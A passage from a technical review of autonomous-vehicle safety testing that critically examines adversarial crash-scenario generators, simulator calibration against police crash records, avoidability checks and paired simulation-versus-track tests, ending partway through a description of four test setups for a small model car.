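Suppose a pedestrian walking at a steady pace would end up half a metre short of the car's path after two seconds. A crash requires the pedestrian to gain that distance. Let the acceleration be a₁ in the first second and a₂ in the next, each with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, a value Koren and colleagues use. The pedestrian gains 1.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ metres. The log-probability of the two accelerations, relative to no disturbance, is −(M₁² + M₂²)/2, where M₁ and M₂ are a₁ and a₂ divided by the standard deviation.

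| Acceleration in each second (m/s²) | Crash? | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | No | 0 | −10,500 |
| 0.3, then 0.1 | Yes | −5 | −2.1 |
| 0.33, then 0 | Yes | −5.6 | −1.5 |
| 0, then 1.0 | Yes | −50 | −2.4 |

Because of the large penalty, any crash earns a higher reward than no crash. The most probable crash is the one in which the pedestrian speeds up gently and early. A dash in the last second is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less probable, but its reward is only 0.3 lower, because the logarithm changes little between large disturbances. The solver therefore loses little reward by choosing a single violent movement.

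*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) relates the Mahalanobis distance, M, to the log-probability. For a normal distribution, the log-probability is −M²/2 plus a constant. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) uses −M as the reward, which would give the dash −10 and the gentle crash −4. This separates the two better but still ranks the crash in the third row slightly above the most probable one.

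Koren and colleagues tested a simple formula-driven car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car reacts only to pedestrians who are already in the road. In one of three cases, it hit a pedestrian who simply kept walking from the kerb, so the solver barely had to intervene. This crash exposed a real flaw, and they suggest making the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two cases, a pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for these crashes, which don't help the designer improve the car.

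They report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. That holds in two cases, but in the case with the real flaw, reinforcement learning needed 43% as many. The tree-search figures are also 100 times the average for a single run, so one run of tree search would have found that flaw in far fewer steps than reinforcement learning did.

"Most likely" here means most likely according to the pedestrian model. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average and chose the model's standard deviations to encourage pedestrians to cross the street. With a different pedestrian model, the search could return a different crash.

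### Changing recorded traffic

Other generators start from a recorded scene and change one or more vehicles' paths until the vehicle under test crashes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of doing this. Gradient-based generators use differentiable formulas for vehicle motion to calculate how a small change in each of another vehicle's steering or acceleration commands would affect its distance to the vehicle under test, then change the commands to reduce that distance.

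A generator called Strive uses a neural network trained to compress recorded traffic into a short list of numbers. Strive changes those numbers and converts them back into paths, which keeps the paths closer to recorded driving. Diffusion models turn random noise into traffic in many small steps, and can nudge the traffic towards a collision during those steps.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which takes the probability of a path into account. Its ideal attacker chooses a path y with a probability proportional to

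p(y) · e^(−J(y)/τ),

where p(y) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, J(y) is the driving software's score when it meets that path, and τ is a temperature set by the tester. Replacing the exponential factor with 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise would give the zero-variance distribution of importance sampling. As τ approaches zero, the attacker always picks the path that lowers the score most, however improbable it is.

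ADV-0 draws a set of candidate paths from a traffic model, estimates a score for each, and picks one at random, weighted by score. It then retrains the traffic model to produce more of the damaging paths. Its main purpose is to improve driving software. Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, software trained against ADV-0 crashed in 24% of scenarios, compared with 32% for software trained only on recorded traffic.

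*SaFeR* (2026) points out that without a constraint of this kind, a search can easily produce crashes that are inevitable or physically implausible. Limits on acceleration and steering rule out impossible movements but not absurd behaviour. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares generated crashes with reconstructions of real ones. Real drivers mostly brake in the last seconds before impact, but the attacking vehicles from Strive and from LD-scene, a diffusion-based generator, mostly accelerated into the collision.

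Likelihood penalties help with this, but they rely on a model of ordinary driving, built from data with few or no crashes. ADV-0 has a theoretical lower limit on the score in real traffic. The limit subtracts a penalty that grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker and the traffic model. At a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting for how much future rewards count, the penalty exceeds the highest possible score once the divergence passes about 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats. An attacker noticeably different from ordinary traffic would probably exceed that divergence.

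Comparing attacks with ordinary driving is also a poor test of realism. Zeng and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare their attackers' accelerations with recorded ones. On the nuScenes dataset, the distance was 0.89 metres per second squared for the attackers, 0.47 for the unedited simulated vehicles and 0.15 between two halves of the recordings. They note that some difference is unavoidable because an attack is not typical driving. Researchers need data from crashes to tell whether a driver would behave like this just before one.

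### Generators based on crash data

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* presents a system called CrashSim. It uses crashes and near-crashes reconstructed from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, along with NHTSA's statistics on how often each type of crash occurs. The starting scenes come from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 urban recordings of 20 seconds each.

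To turn a recorded scene into a crash, CrashSim takes these steps:

1. A model that interprets images and text studies an overhead view of the scene, along with the crash statistics, and picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash.
2. A search of the crash library finds a real event of a similar type with similar motion.
3. CrashSim copies how far the vehicle in that event moved and turned in each half-second, and applies those movements from the chosen vehicle's current position.
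4. A diffusion model generates the traffic. It follows the copied path and reproduces the times at which the real driver noticed the danger and began to respond.

The emergency response made up 32% of the sequence of events in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim's crashes, and 12% in CrashSim's crashes without the crash library, so the library closed about half the gap. The mix of crash types was close to the real one. The total variation distance was 0.093, meaning about 9% of the crashes would have to change category to match the real statistics exactly. Without the model that interprets the scene, the distance was 0.281. The agreement is partly due to that model's instructions, which include the real crash statistics.

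The resulting set, nuCrash, contains more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. Five planners (software components that choose the vehicle's path) drove through both nuCrash and the original recordings. The gap between the best and worst normalised performance widened from 0.08 on the recordings to 0.58 on nuCrash. Planners that learned from recorded driving mainly had more severe collisions, while those that followed written rules tended to drive jerkily or fail to complete the route. These results are useful to developers, but they don't show how often any of the planners would crash on the road.

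Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, aimed to steer simulated traffic towards a chosen type of crash. Their experiments used synthetic crash data, despite the title. For one-way traffic, they combined vehicles recorded at different times on German highways so that they collided. For intersections, they ran a traffic model until simulated road users collided. They collected 7,000 examples of each of three crash types in both settings and trained a neural network to recognise the patterns.

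| Intended crash in one-way traffic | Runs with any crash: baseline | Runs with any crash: new method | Runs with the intended crash: baseline | Runs with the intended crash: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| Right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| Front impact | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Each percentage comes from 1,000 runs. The method works well for sideswipes, but it produced fewer front impacts than the baseline when front impacts were the target. At intersections, it produced the intended crash in 3.5% to 5.9% of runs, more often than the baseline for all three crash types. Lu and colleagues measured realism by comparing the vehicles' relative positions at impact with those in their crash data. The positions usually matched better than the baseline's, but the crash data is synthetic, so the match doesn't show that the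 generated crashes resemble real ones. They also do not name the driving system under test, so the results cannot be applied to a particular car.

In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) used real crashes and a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo 7.0. Zhou started with 143 crashes between two passenger cars, recorded on video in China between 2017 and 2023, and focused on rear-end crashes, the most common type. Four numbers describe each scenario: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and how hard the car in front brakes. Dividing each number's range into steps gives 60,480 combinations.

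The search starts from one combination, changes a number, and looks for untested combinations nearby. It usually keeps a change that makes the scenario more dangerous, and sometimes keeps one that makes it safer to avoid getting stuck. After 11,000 tests, 23.0% of the scenarios had ended in a crash, compared with 13.5% for a genetic algorithm and 4.4% for random selection. Zhou reports that the search found 96.8% of the crash scenarios.

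That last figure seems right. If 4.4% of all combinations end in a crash, there should be about 2,600 crash scenarios, and the search found about 2,500. The published percentages imply that each of the other methods ran about 15,000 tests, not the stated 11,000, so the adaptive search found more crashes with fewer tests. The range of each number in a scenario comes from real crashes, but Zhou combined the numbers freely, so some combinations may never occur on a road. All the scenarios take place in daylight and clear weather on a straight, dry road.

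### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A crash reveals a fault in the vehicle under test only if a better driver could have avoided it. In the harshest combination in Zhou's grid, the vehicle is travelling at 16.5 metres per second, 13.5 metres behind a car that is travelling at 5.5 metres per second and braking at 1.85 metres per second squared. If the test begins in this state, the vehicle must decelerate at 6.3 metres per second squared to avoid a crash, even if it brakes immediately. If it brakes half a second later, it must decelerate at 11 metres per second squared, which is more than most tyres can achieve on a dry road. CrashSim's guidance rewards realistic motion and a collision but doesn't require that the vehicle under test could have avoided the crash.

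In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) simulate crashes first and then check whether they were avoidable. One language model writes scenarios for the CARLA simulator, and a more capable one advises it when the search stops making progress. Crashes occurred in 90.8% of the resulting scenarios. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the two seconds before it, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop.

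By this test, only 60% of the crashes were avoidable. The share was 40% under one rule for the car's speed and 80% under another. The test is lenient, because it would count a crash as avoidable even if the car had free space beside it only a tenth of a second before impact, too late to move there. Ghazal and colleagues call the result weak evidence that a crash exposes a correctable fault.

Zeng and colleagues designed their generator to produce scenarios in which the tested car can avoid the crash. A language model turns a written description of a scenario, such as a cut-in, into a formal specification of what each vehicle must do. The generator first plans the attacking vehicle's path against a car that doesn't react. It then fixes that path and looks for a response that avoids the crash but starts only after the attack has become visible. When Zeng and colleagues let the generator adjust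 both vehicles to satisfy any requirement, with everything else unchanged, it tended to cancel the attack by moving the attacker away, which reduced the share of valid scenarios from 71% to 1%.

Checking software that shares no code with the specification accepted 284 of 400 attempts. In all 284, a car could have avoided the crash by keeping its course until the attack was visible, waiting for a short reaction delay, and then braking in its lane at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Two learned planners still failed on these scenarios 5 to 15 percentage points more often than on the unedited versions, and nearly all the extra failures were collisions with the attacker in which the planner was at fault. This is much better evidence of a fault in the planners than a high crash rate alone.

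However, an avoidability check makes the scenarios less suitable for estimating a crash rate. Crashes that no driver could avoid still injure people and count in road statistics, so if the tester discards them, the remaining crashes are only part of the total.

### Crashes caused by faults in the simulator

An adversarial search looks for anything the simulator records as a crash, including crashes that occur only because of simulator error. Suppose 10% of the crashes in a simulator are false, perhaps because its vehicles are slightly too wide. Crude Monte Carlo would then overestimate the crash rate by about 11%, but an adversarial search may return only false crashes if they are easier to reach than real ones.

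Penalizing unlikely disturbances doesn't stop a search from returning false crashes, which occur only because of simulator error. Suppose disturbances are normally distributed, and a disturbance of 3 standard deviations triggers a false crash while a genuine crash requires one of 5. The false crash is then e⁸, or about 3,000, times more probable, so a search for the most likely failure should return it instead of the genuine crash.

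Traffic that doesn't react properly is a common source of false crashes. CrashSim generated nuCrash with the vehicle under test following its recorded path, and only later let the planners drive, so a planner that brakes early could be hit from behind, as in a replayed recording. The study lists more reactive traffic as future work. Lu and colleagues' intersection crashes raise a similar concern because they come from a traffic model trained mainly on normal driving. The generator learned to imitate these collisions, which may reflect the traffic model's errors.

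One remedy is to count only crashes in which the tested vehicle is at fault, as Zeng and colleagues do in their planner tests. This removes most false rear-end crashes, but also genuine ones in which the tested vehicle brakes for no reason and the driver behind can't stop. Another is to check each crash with independent software. When Zeng and colleagues applied their checks to scenarios from the best competing method, they found that 43% were invalid, even though that method had optimised them to meet similar requirements. Independent checks miss errors that both programs share, such as a missing type of road user or an unrealistic camera image. Testers can also repeat the most important crashes in another simulator or on a test track, but this is practical only for a few dozen crashes, not thousands.

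### Why the share of crashes is not a crash rate

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) reports an 85% "collision failure rate", the share of generated scenarios that end in a crash. This rate depends on the generator at least as much as on the car. The ADV-0 study tested one trained driving program on scenarios from nine sources, all based on the same kind of recorded traffic.

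| Source of the traffic | Share of scenarios with a crash |
|---|---|
| GOOSE | 13.9% |
| Unmodified recordings | 16.8% |
| KING | 21.3% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 35.4% |
| CAT | 36.8% |
| SEAL | 37.6% |
| ADV-0 | 40.7% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 69.6% |

The share varied fivefold although the driving program was the same throughout. One of the generators even caused fewer crashes than the unmodified recordings.

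A single setting can have a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues can choose how hard the car will need to brake by the time it can respond. They compared their default scenarios with harder versions of the same cases, in which they set the required braking to 4 metres per second squared.

| Scenarios | Flow Planner: default | Flow Planner: harder | Diffusion Planner: default | Diffusion Planner: harder |
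|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes, nuScenes | 13% | 42% | 8% | 11% |
| Car ahead brakes, CommonRoad | 14% | 57% | 9% | 28% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 9% | 58% | 2% | 15% |

Flow Planner failed more often in every row, which suggests that it is the weaker of the two at emergency braking. But the ratio between the two planners' failure rates ranges from less than 2 to about 4.5, so these results can't show how much more often it would crash on the road.

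The safer of two cars can have the higher share. Suppose one car crashes only in one fairly common situation, while another crashes in fifty situations that together are a thousand times rarer. A search for any failure has many more ways to make the second car crash, even though the first is far more dangerous in ordinary traffic.

To estimate a crash rate from the results, the tester needs each scenario's likelihood ratio, which Feng and colleagues could calculate for their altered traffic. An optimiser that moves step by step towards a crash usually doesn't provide the probability of generating each scenario, which the ratio requires. The crashes it finds can still help the tester choose a proposal distribution, as the failures found by splitting did in Norden and colleagues' tests of OpenPilot.

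Zhou's grid could give a crash rate more directly, because the search found nearly all the combinations in which Apollo crashes. A tester who knew how often each of the 60,480 combinations occurs in traffic could add up the frequencies of the crash scenarios to get the crash rate for this one type of encounter, apart from the few scenarios that the search missed. The crash records can't supply those frequencies, because they show how often a situation occurs among crashes, not how often drivers encounter it. Random selection can't supply them either, because its 4.4% is the share of combinations that end in a crash when all are equally likely, which is not true of any road.

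## Comparing simulated crashes with crash records

Researchers can check a simulated crash rate by comparing it with police records of real crashes. The crash rates in two University of Michigan simulators are within about 3% of the recorded rates, but the builders adjusted the simulated rates until they matched. A match on quantities that nobody adjusted, such as crash severity, is better evidence that a simulator is realistic. Even then, the records mostly cover crashes between human drivers, who may drive differently around an automated car.

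### Why a model of ordinary driving gets crash rates wrong

Human drivers crash about once per million miles, according to a 2023 paper by Yan and colleagues, so the recordings a traffic model learns from contain hardly any examples of the last seconds before a collision. The model has to extrapolate, and a small error in the tail of a distribution can change the simulated rate of a rare crash by a large factor.

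Because errors build up over time, simulators that learn from recordings can produce far too many crashes. Yan and colleagues give SimNet as an example. Standard driving formulas produce too few, and the highway traffic they generate in SUMO has no crashes at all. Learned models can also underestimate the crash rate. In their 2021 paper on highway traffic, Yan and colleagues describe an automated car following a human driver. If the model gets the human's behaviour slightly wrong, dangerously short gaps may become too rare after a few time steps.

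### How NeuralNDE produces crashes

NeuralNDE, the simulator in the 2023 paper, has three components that together produce realistic traffic and a chosen number of crashes.

The first, a behaviour network, predicts where each vehicle will go. It is a Transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, and processes each vehicle much as a language model processes a word. It takes in the last five positions and headings of up to 32 vehicles, at 0.4-second intervals, and outputs a probability distribution for their next movements. The simulator draws each vehicle's movement at random from that distribution. During training, a second network classified paths as simulated or recorded, which pushed the behaviour network towards more realistic traffic.

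If two vehicles would overlap at the next time step, a safety-mapping network changes their movements as if a force were pushing them apart. Yan and colleagues found that this correction reduces the excess of crashes by several orders of magnitude.

The third component, the conflict critic, lets some crashes happen anyway. When the behaviour network predicts a crash, the conflict critic skips the correction with an acceptance probability p. To find p, Yan and colleagues start with a guess, run the simulation, and update the guess:

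new p = old p × (recorded crash rate / simulated crash rate).

They repeat this until the two rates are close. They then give each crash type its own acceptance probability, which is p times that type's share of recorded crashes divided by its share of simulated crashes.

If an acceptance probability of 1% produces four times as many crashes as the records show, the next guess is 0.25%. If sideswipes make up 40% of the simulated crashes but 20% of the recorded ones, the acceptance probability for sideswipes is then halved to 0.125%.

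### The Ann Arbor roundabout

Yan and colleagues tested NeuralNDE on a busy two-lane Ann Arbor roundabout that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the traffic, and the crash data came from police reports from 2016 to 2020. In about 15,000 simulated hours, the crash rate was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in the records. Both are about one crash per 8,000 kilometres.

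The mix of crash types also matched, as it should after the second adjustment. Crash severity is a better test because the acceptance probabilities don't depend on it. Yan and colleagues calculated each vehicle's change in speed on impact, converted it into an injury level, and got a distribution close to the one in the police reports. This supports the simulator, but not very strongly, because most crashes at a roundabout are probably slow and a model with realistic speeds would get most of the severities right.

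Near misses in the simulator also closely matched those in the recorded traffic, both in the distances between vehicles less than 10 metres apart and in the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Again, nobody adjusted the simulator to produce this match, but the behaviour network had learned from recordings of the same roundabout. The match therefore shows that the network learned the local traffic well, but not that it could predict near misses elsewhere.

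Predicting the crash rate of a second roundabout, without adjusting the acceptance probabilities again, would be a much harder test. Yan and colleagues modeled a roundabout in Germany but compared only ordinary driving there. They also simulated a small road network with a roundabout and a four-way stop. The reference traffic for that network came from the SUMO simulator, so the experiment shows only that NeuralNDE can imitate another simulator.

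The study does not report a crash rate for an automated car in this traffic. Testing one there could give misleading results, because the safety-mapping network might move other vehicles out of the way whenever the automated car made a mistake, which would make the car look safer than it is.

### The Mcity safety assessment

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a larger simulation that a University of Michigan team used to assess driving software. The simulation reproduces the Mcity test site, with a 1,000-foot main road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

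The background vehicles follow standard driving formulas, plus random human errors in which a driver overlooks a nearby vehicle for a while. The methods part of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* explains how the team sets the probabilities of these errors. The simulated frequency of crash type k is approximately

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ,

where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of human error i to crashes of type k, and Iᵢ is the factor by which the team scales that error's probability. An optimiser chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the simulated frequencies as close as possible to the recorded ones. Doubling an error's probability doesn't exactly double the crashes it causes, so the team runs the simulation again and repeats the adjustment.

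The simulated crash rate was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to Ann Arbor's. The first version of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from May 2025, says that the team calibrated the error probabilities to match the rate, types and locations, though the team also presents the match as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. They had no real data to check traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights against.

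The recorded rate may also be the wrong target. It appears to be an average for the whole state, including motorways and country roads, while the simulated streets are urban with a 30 mph limit. A statewide average can fit particular roads badly. The Ann Arbor roundabout, for example, has about 65 times as many crashes per mile as the Michigan average, although it is unusually dangerous and the calculation counts only the distance driven inside it.

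The simulation also includes fewer kinds of driver error than real crashes do. Its drivers crash because they overlook something, whereas a national survey cited by the team attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor control of the car and 7% to sleep. The simulated lapses therefore have to account for real crashes caused by driving too fast or misjudging a gap, and an automated car may avoid one kind of mistake more easily than another.

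### Results for Autoware and Tesla

The team ran about 3,500 simulated laps with Autoware.Universe in accelerated traffic. Autoware's estimated crash rate, 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, is about 1,000 times the recorded human rate. But the human figure counts crashes, not crashed cars. If every recorded crash involved two cars, the human rate per car would be twice as high, and Autoware's rate would be about 500 times that. The Autoware estimate leaves out laps in which the car got stuck and, like the TeraSim result, any crashes that perception errors would cause.

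In a separate test of 14 driving skills, the team ran 783 test cases three times each. A single collision meant that Autoware failed the skill. It passed six, including responding to cut-ins, traffic lights and pedestrians at crosswalks. It failed these eight:

| Situation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71% |
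| Another car turns left across its path | 56% |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware merges into the roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right in front of it | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

The team chose the cases to cover several levels of difficulty, so these percentages aren't crash rates, but they are still useful for diagnosing failures. In collisions with cars merging into the roundabout, Autoware had usually reacted within 1.5 seconds but braked far too gently.

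The results depend on how the team generates the cases. Autoware also passed six skills in the 2025 version, but it failed two of them (turning left across traffic and merging into a roundabout) in the 2026 version. Two other skills, responding to cut-ins and to a car drifting over from the next lane, went from fail to pass. The crash rate and the number of laps are identical in both versions, so the crash rate probably comes from the same runs.

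The team also tested a real Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving at about 20 mph on the Mcity track. The Tesla avoided a dummy car turning left in all five cases and a dummy child stepping into the road in all five. Ten passes are weak evidence of safety, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. A real Lincoln running Autoware crashed during its track laps, but only into virtual vehicles.

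### What a tuned crash rate leaves open

A simulator can match the total crash rate and still produce dangerous errors too often or too rarely. The crash rate is the frequency of these errors multiplied by the chance that one ends in a crash, and tuning the simulator to match the crash rate constrains only this product.

Suppose human drivers crash 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile in each of two simulators. Drivers in the first often have lapses but usually avoid crashing, while lapses in the second are rarer but more likely to cause a crash. A tester puts the same automated car in both. The car never causes a crash itself, but it crashes after 10% of other drivers' lapses.

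| | Frequent lapses | Rare lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses by other drivers | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Share that end in a crash for a human driver | 3% | 30% |
| Human crashes per mile | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Automated car's crashes per mile | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The automated car is about three times as dangerous as a human driver in the first simulator and about a third as dangerous in the second. Crash records can't show which simulator is right, but counts of near misses can, because the first simulator would produce many more. The near-miss comparison at the Ann Arbor roundabout is therefore more informative than the match in crash rates, and the lack of one in the Mcity assessment is a serious gap.

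| Quantity | Ann Arbor roundabout | Mcity |
|---|---|---|
| Total crash rate | Tuned to records | Tuned to records |
| Crash types | Tuned to records | Tuned to records |
| Crash locations | Single location | Tuned to records |
| Crash severity | Matches without tuning | No comparison with records |
| Near misses | Match without tuning | No comparison with records |
| Speeds | Match, after training on local traffic | No real data to compare |

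Kalra and Paddock estimate that crash records cover only about half of all crashes. A simulator that counts every contact between vehicles, but is tuned to match the total in police reports, would then produce about half as many crashes as it should. Its background drivers would probably make too few dangerous errors, which would make an automated car look safer than it is. Comparing the car's fully recorded crashes with the police-reported human rate has the opposite effect, making the car look less safe, but the two biases may not cancel out.

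A close match is also weaker evidence of a simulator's accuracy when the records contain few crashes. The roundabout's simulated and recorded rates differ by 3%, but the records would need about 900 crashes for their random error to be that small. The uncertainty is larger for individual crash types. If a type appears five times in the records, its frequency has a standard error of about 45%, and a simulator tuned to match that frequency exactly will reproduce any random error in it.

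### How people drive around automated cars

Even a perfect model of crashes between human drivers may simulate crashes with automated cars inaccurately. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently around automated cars and that NeuralNDE may need to account for this.

Most of the evidence suggests that people leave automated cars less room. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several studies, including a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated car and followed more closely. The researchers attributed this to drivers taking advantage of the car's cautious driving. Rahmati and colleagues also found that people followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. Recordings from Waymo's cars show the same tendency, along with less steady driving.

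The findings aren't entirely consistent. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites an analysis that included recordings from Lyft's automated cars and also found that people followed more closely but kept a steadier distance. It also describes an 18-person field test, possibly Soni and colleagues' experiment, that found smaller gaps but no significant difference in car-following behaviour.

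Following more closely would make some crashes more likely. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the car behind avoids a collision only if its driver starts braking within the time gap between them. Reducing that gap from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds leaves a distracted driver 0.3 seconds less to react. A simulator tuned to crashes between human-driven cars would then underestimate how often people run into the back of an automated car.

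The change in behaviour also depends on how the automated car drives. In a driving-simulator study by Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, people responded significantly differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield, or adapted to what they did. In a game-theoretic analysis that the cut-in study also reviews, Millard-Ball argues that if a car always yields, other road users will do best by always taking the gap. People would need time to learn this, so data from the first few automated cars on the road may not show how drivers will treat them once they are common.

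*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why safety margins might change. Drivers may follow differently, or they may drive as before but behind vehicles that behave differently. The study fits a car-following model whose settings depend on whether the vehicle ahead is automated. Traffic simulators could use such a model, but testers would still need records of crashes with automated vehicles to check the simulated crash rate.

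### Crash-causation models

Another way to simulate realistic crashes is to start with real ones and model why the driver failed to avoid them. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation for virtual safety impact*, used reconstructions of 44 rear-end crashes from Volvo's accident database. They kept the lead car's motion and replaced the following driver's braking with that of a driver model.

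The model assumes that an attentive driver brakes in time when the car ahead starts to grow quickly in their view. Crashes happen because the driver is looking away or doesn't brake hard enough. The model therefore has two random variables:

- How much longer the driver looks away after the time to collision, judged from the growing image of the car ahead, falls to 5 seconds. This is zero in 85% of cases and can be as long as 6.6 seconds.
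- The hardest braking the driver uses, from 3.75 to 10.25 metres per second squared. Drivers often brake less hard than the car can, even just before a crash.

Yang and colleagues combined 67 glance durations with 15 braking levels to create 1,005 versions of each crash. They treated the two variables as independent, so the probability of each version is the probability of its glance duration multiplied by that of its braking level. They ran every version with and without an experimental automatic braking system, for a total of 88,440 simulations. The system prevented 84.5% of the simulated crashes and lowered the average impact speed from 26 to 3 kilometres per hour, counting a prevented crash as zero.

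The glance durations come from everyday driving and the braking levels from real crashes, both in a large US study. Because the modellers don't adjust an acceptance probability or an error rate to reach a chosen number of crashes, comparing the generated crashes with separate records is a better test than it would be for a simulator tuned that way. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bärgman and colleagues that validated this kind of model for rear-end crashes.

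The method doesn't provide a crash rate per mile, because every simulation begins with a situation that ended in a crash. To calculate one, a tester would need to know how often such situations arise, including the many that end safely. The 44 crashes are also a narrow sample. All involved Volvos in Sweden, on roads with a speed limit of at least 70 kilometres per hour, and caused damage that cost more than €4,000 to repair. A random sample of 44 rear-end crashes would have a 41% chance of missing a type that makes up 2% of the total. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) aims to include minor crashes as well as severe ones.

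A tester could also use the driver model to simulate the drivers behind an automated car. The car's own software would decide when to brake, and the glance data would give the chance that the driver behind was looking away. The simulation could then estimate how often unnecessary braking causes a rear-end crash, provided that drivers watch an automated car as closely as any other.

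## Paired tests in simulation and on real vehicles

In a paired test, the tester runs the same driving software through the same scenario, once in simulation and once on a real vehicle, and compares the results. This checks the simulator more directly than crash records can, because any difference must come from the simulated sensors, vehicle dynamics or timing, or from chance. In the notation of importance sampling, a paired test checks I(x), whether the vehicle crashes in scenario x, but not f(x), how often that scenario occurs in traffic, because the tester chooses the scenarios.

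### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes paired tests with a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo 3.5 software. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross and then hesitates. The team built a digital copy of a Californian test site and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from its front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

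The team then repeated seven versions at the real site, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at identifying dangerous versions of the scenario but much worse at predicting the result of a single run. One version had a minimum distance of 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track. Some of that spread probably came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Over all 23 runs, the correlation between the simulated and real minimum distances is about 0.5. Collecting more runs would be slow, because eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half to drive it.

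A simulator can raise a false alarm, where the car fails only in simulation, or give false confidence, where it fails only in reality. Let s be the share of scenarios that the car fails in simulation, a the chance that it also fails those in reality, and b the chance that it fails a scenario in reality after passing it in simulation. The real failure rate is then

as + b(1 − s).

With the track results (s = 2%, a = 5/8, b = 1/15), the first term is about 1.3% and the second is 6.5%, so false alarms hardly matter. These figures overstate the real failure rate because the team chose most of the "safe" versions from near the unsafe ones. But when failures are rare, the car passes almost every scenario in simulation, so even a tiny b can account for most of the real failure rate. If the simulated crash rate is one in a million and every simulated crash is genuine, a b of one in a million makes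 the real rate twice what it would be if b were zero. Showing that b is no higher than that would take about 3 million real tests without a crash, by the same formula that Kalra and Paddock use for deaths.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real outcomes agree. They call it a first step towards safety claims that rest on simulation.

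### Four ways of testing a small car

To find out which parts of a simulator cause these disagreements, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a small model car with a camera and a lidar-type depth sensor. They ran it on indoor tracks in four ways:

- **Simulation:** the car and its sensors are both simulated.
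- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** a real car drives around the track, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality:** a real car uses its real sensors, and a computer adds virtual objects to the sensor data.
- **Real:** the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

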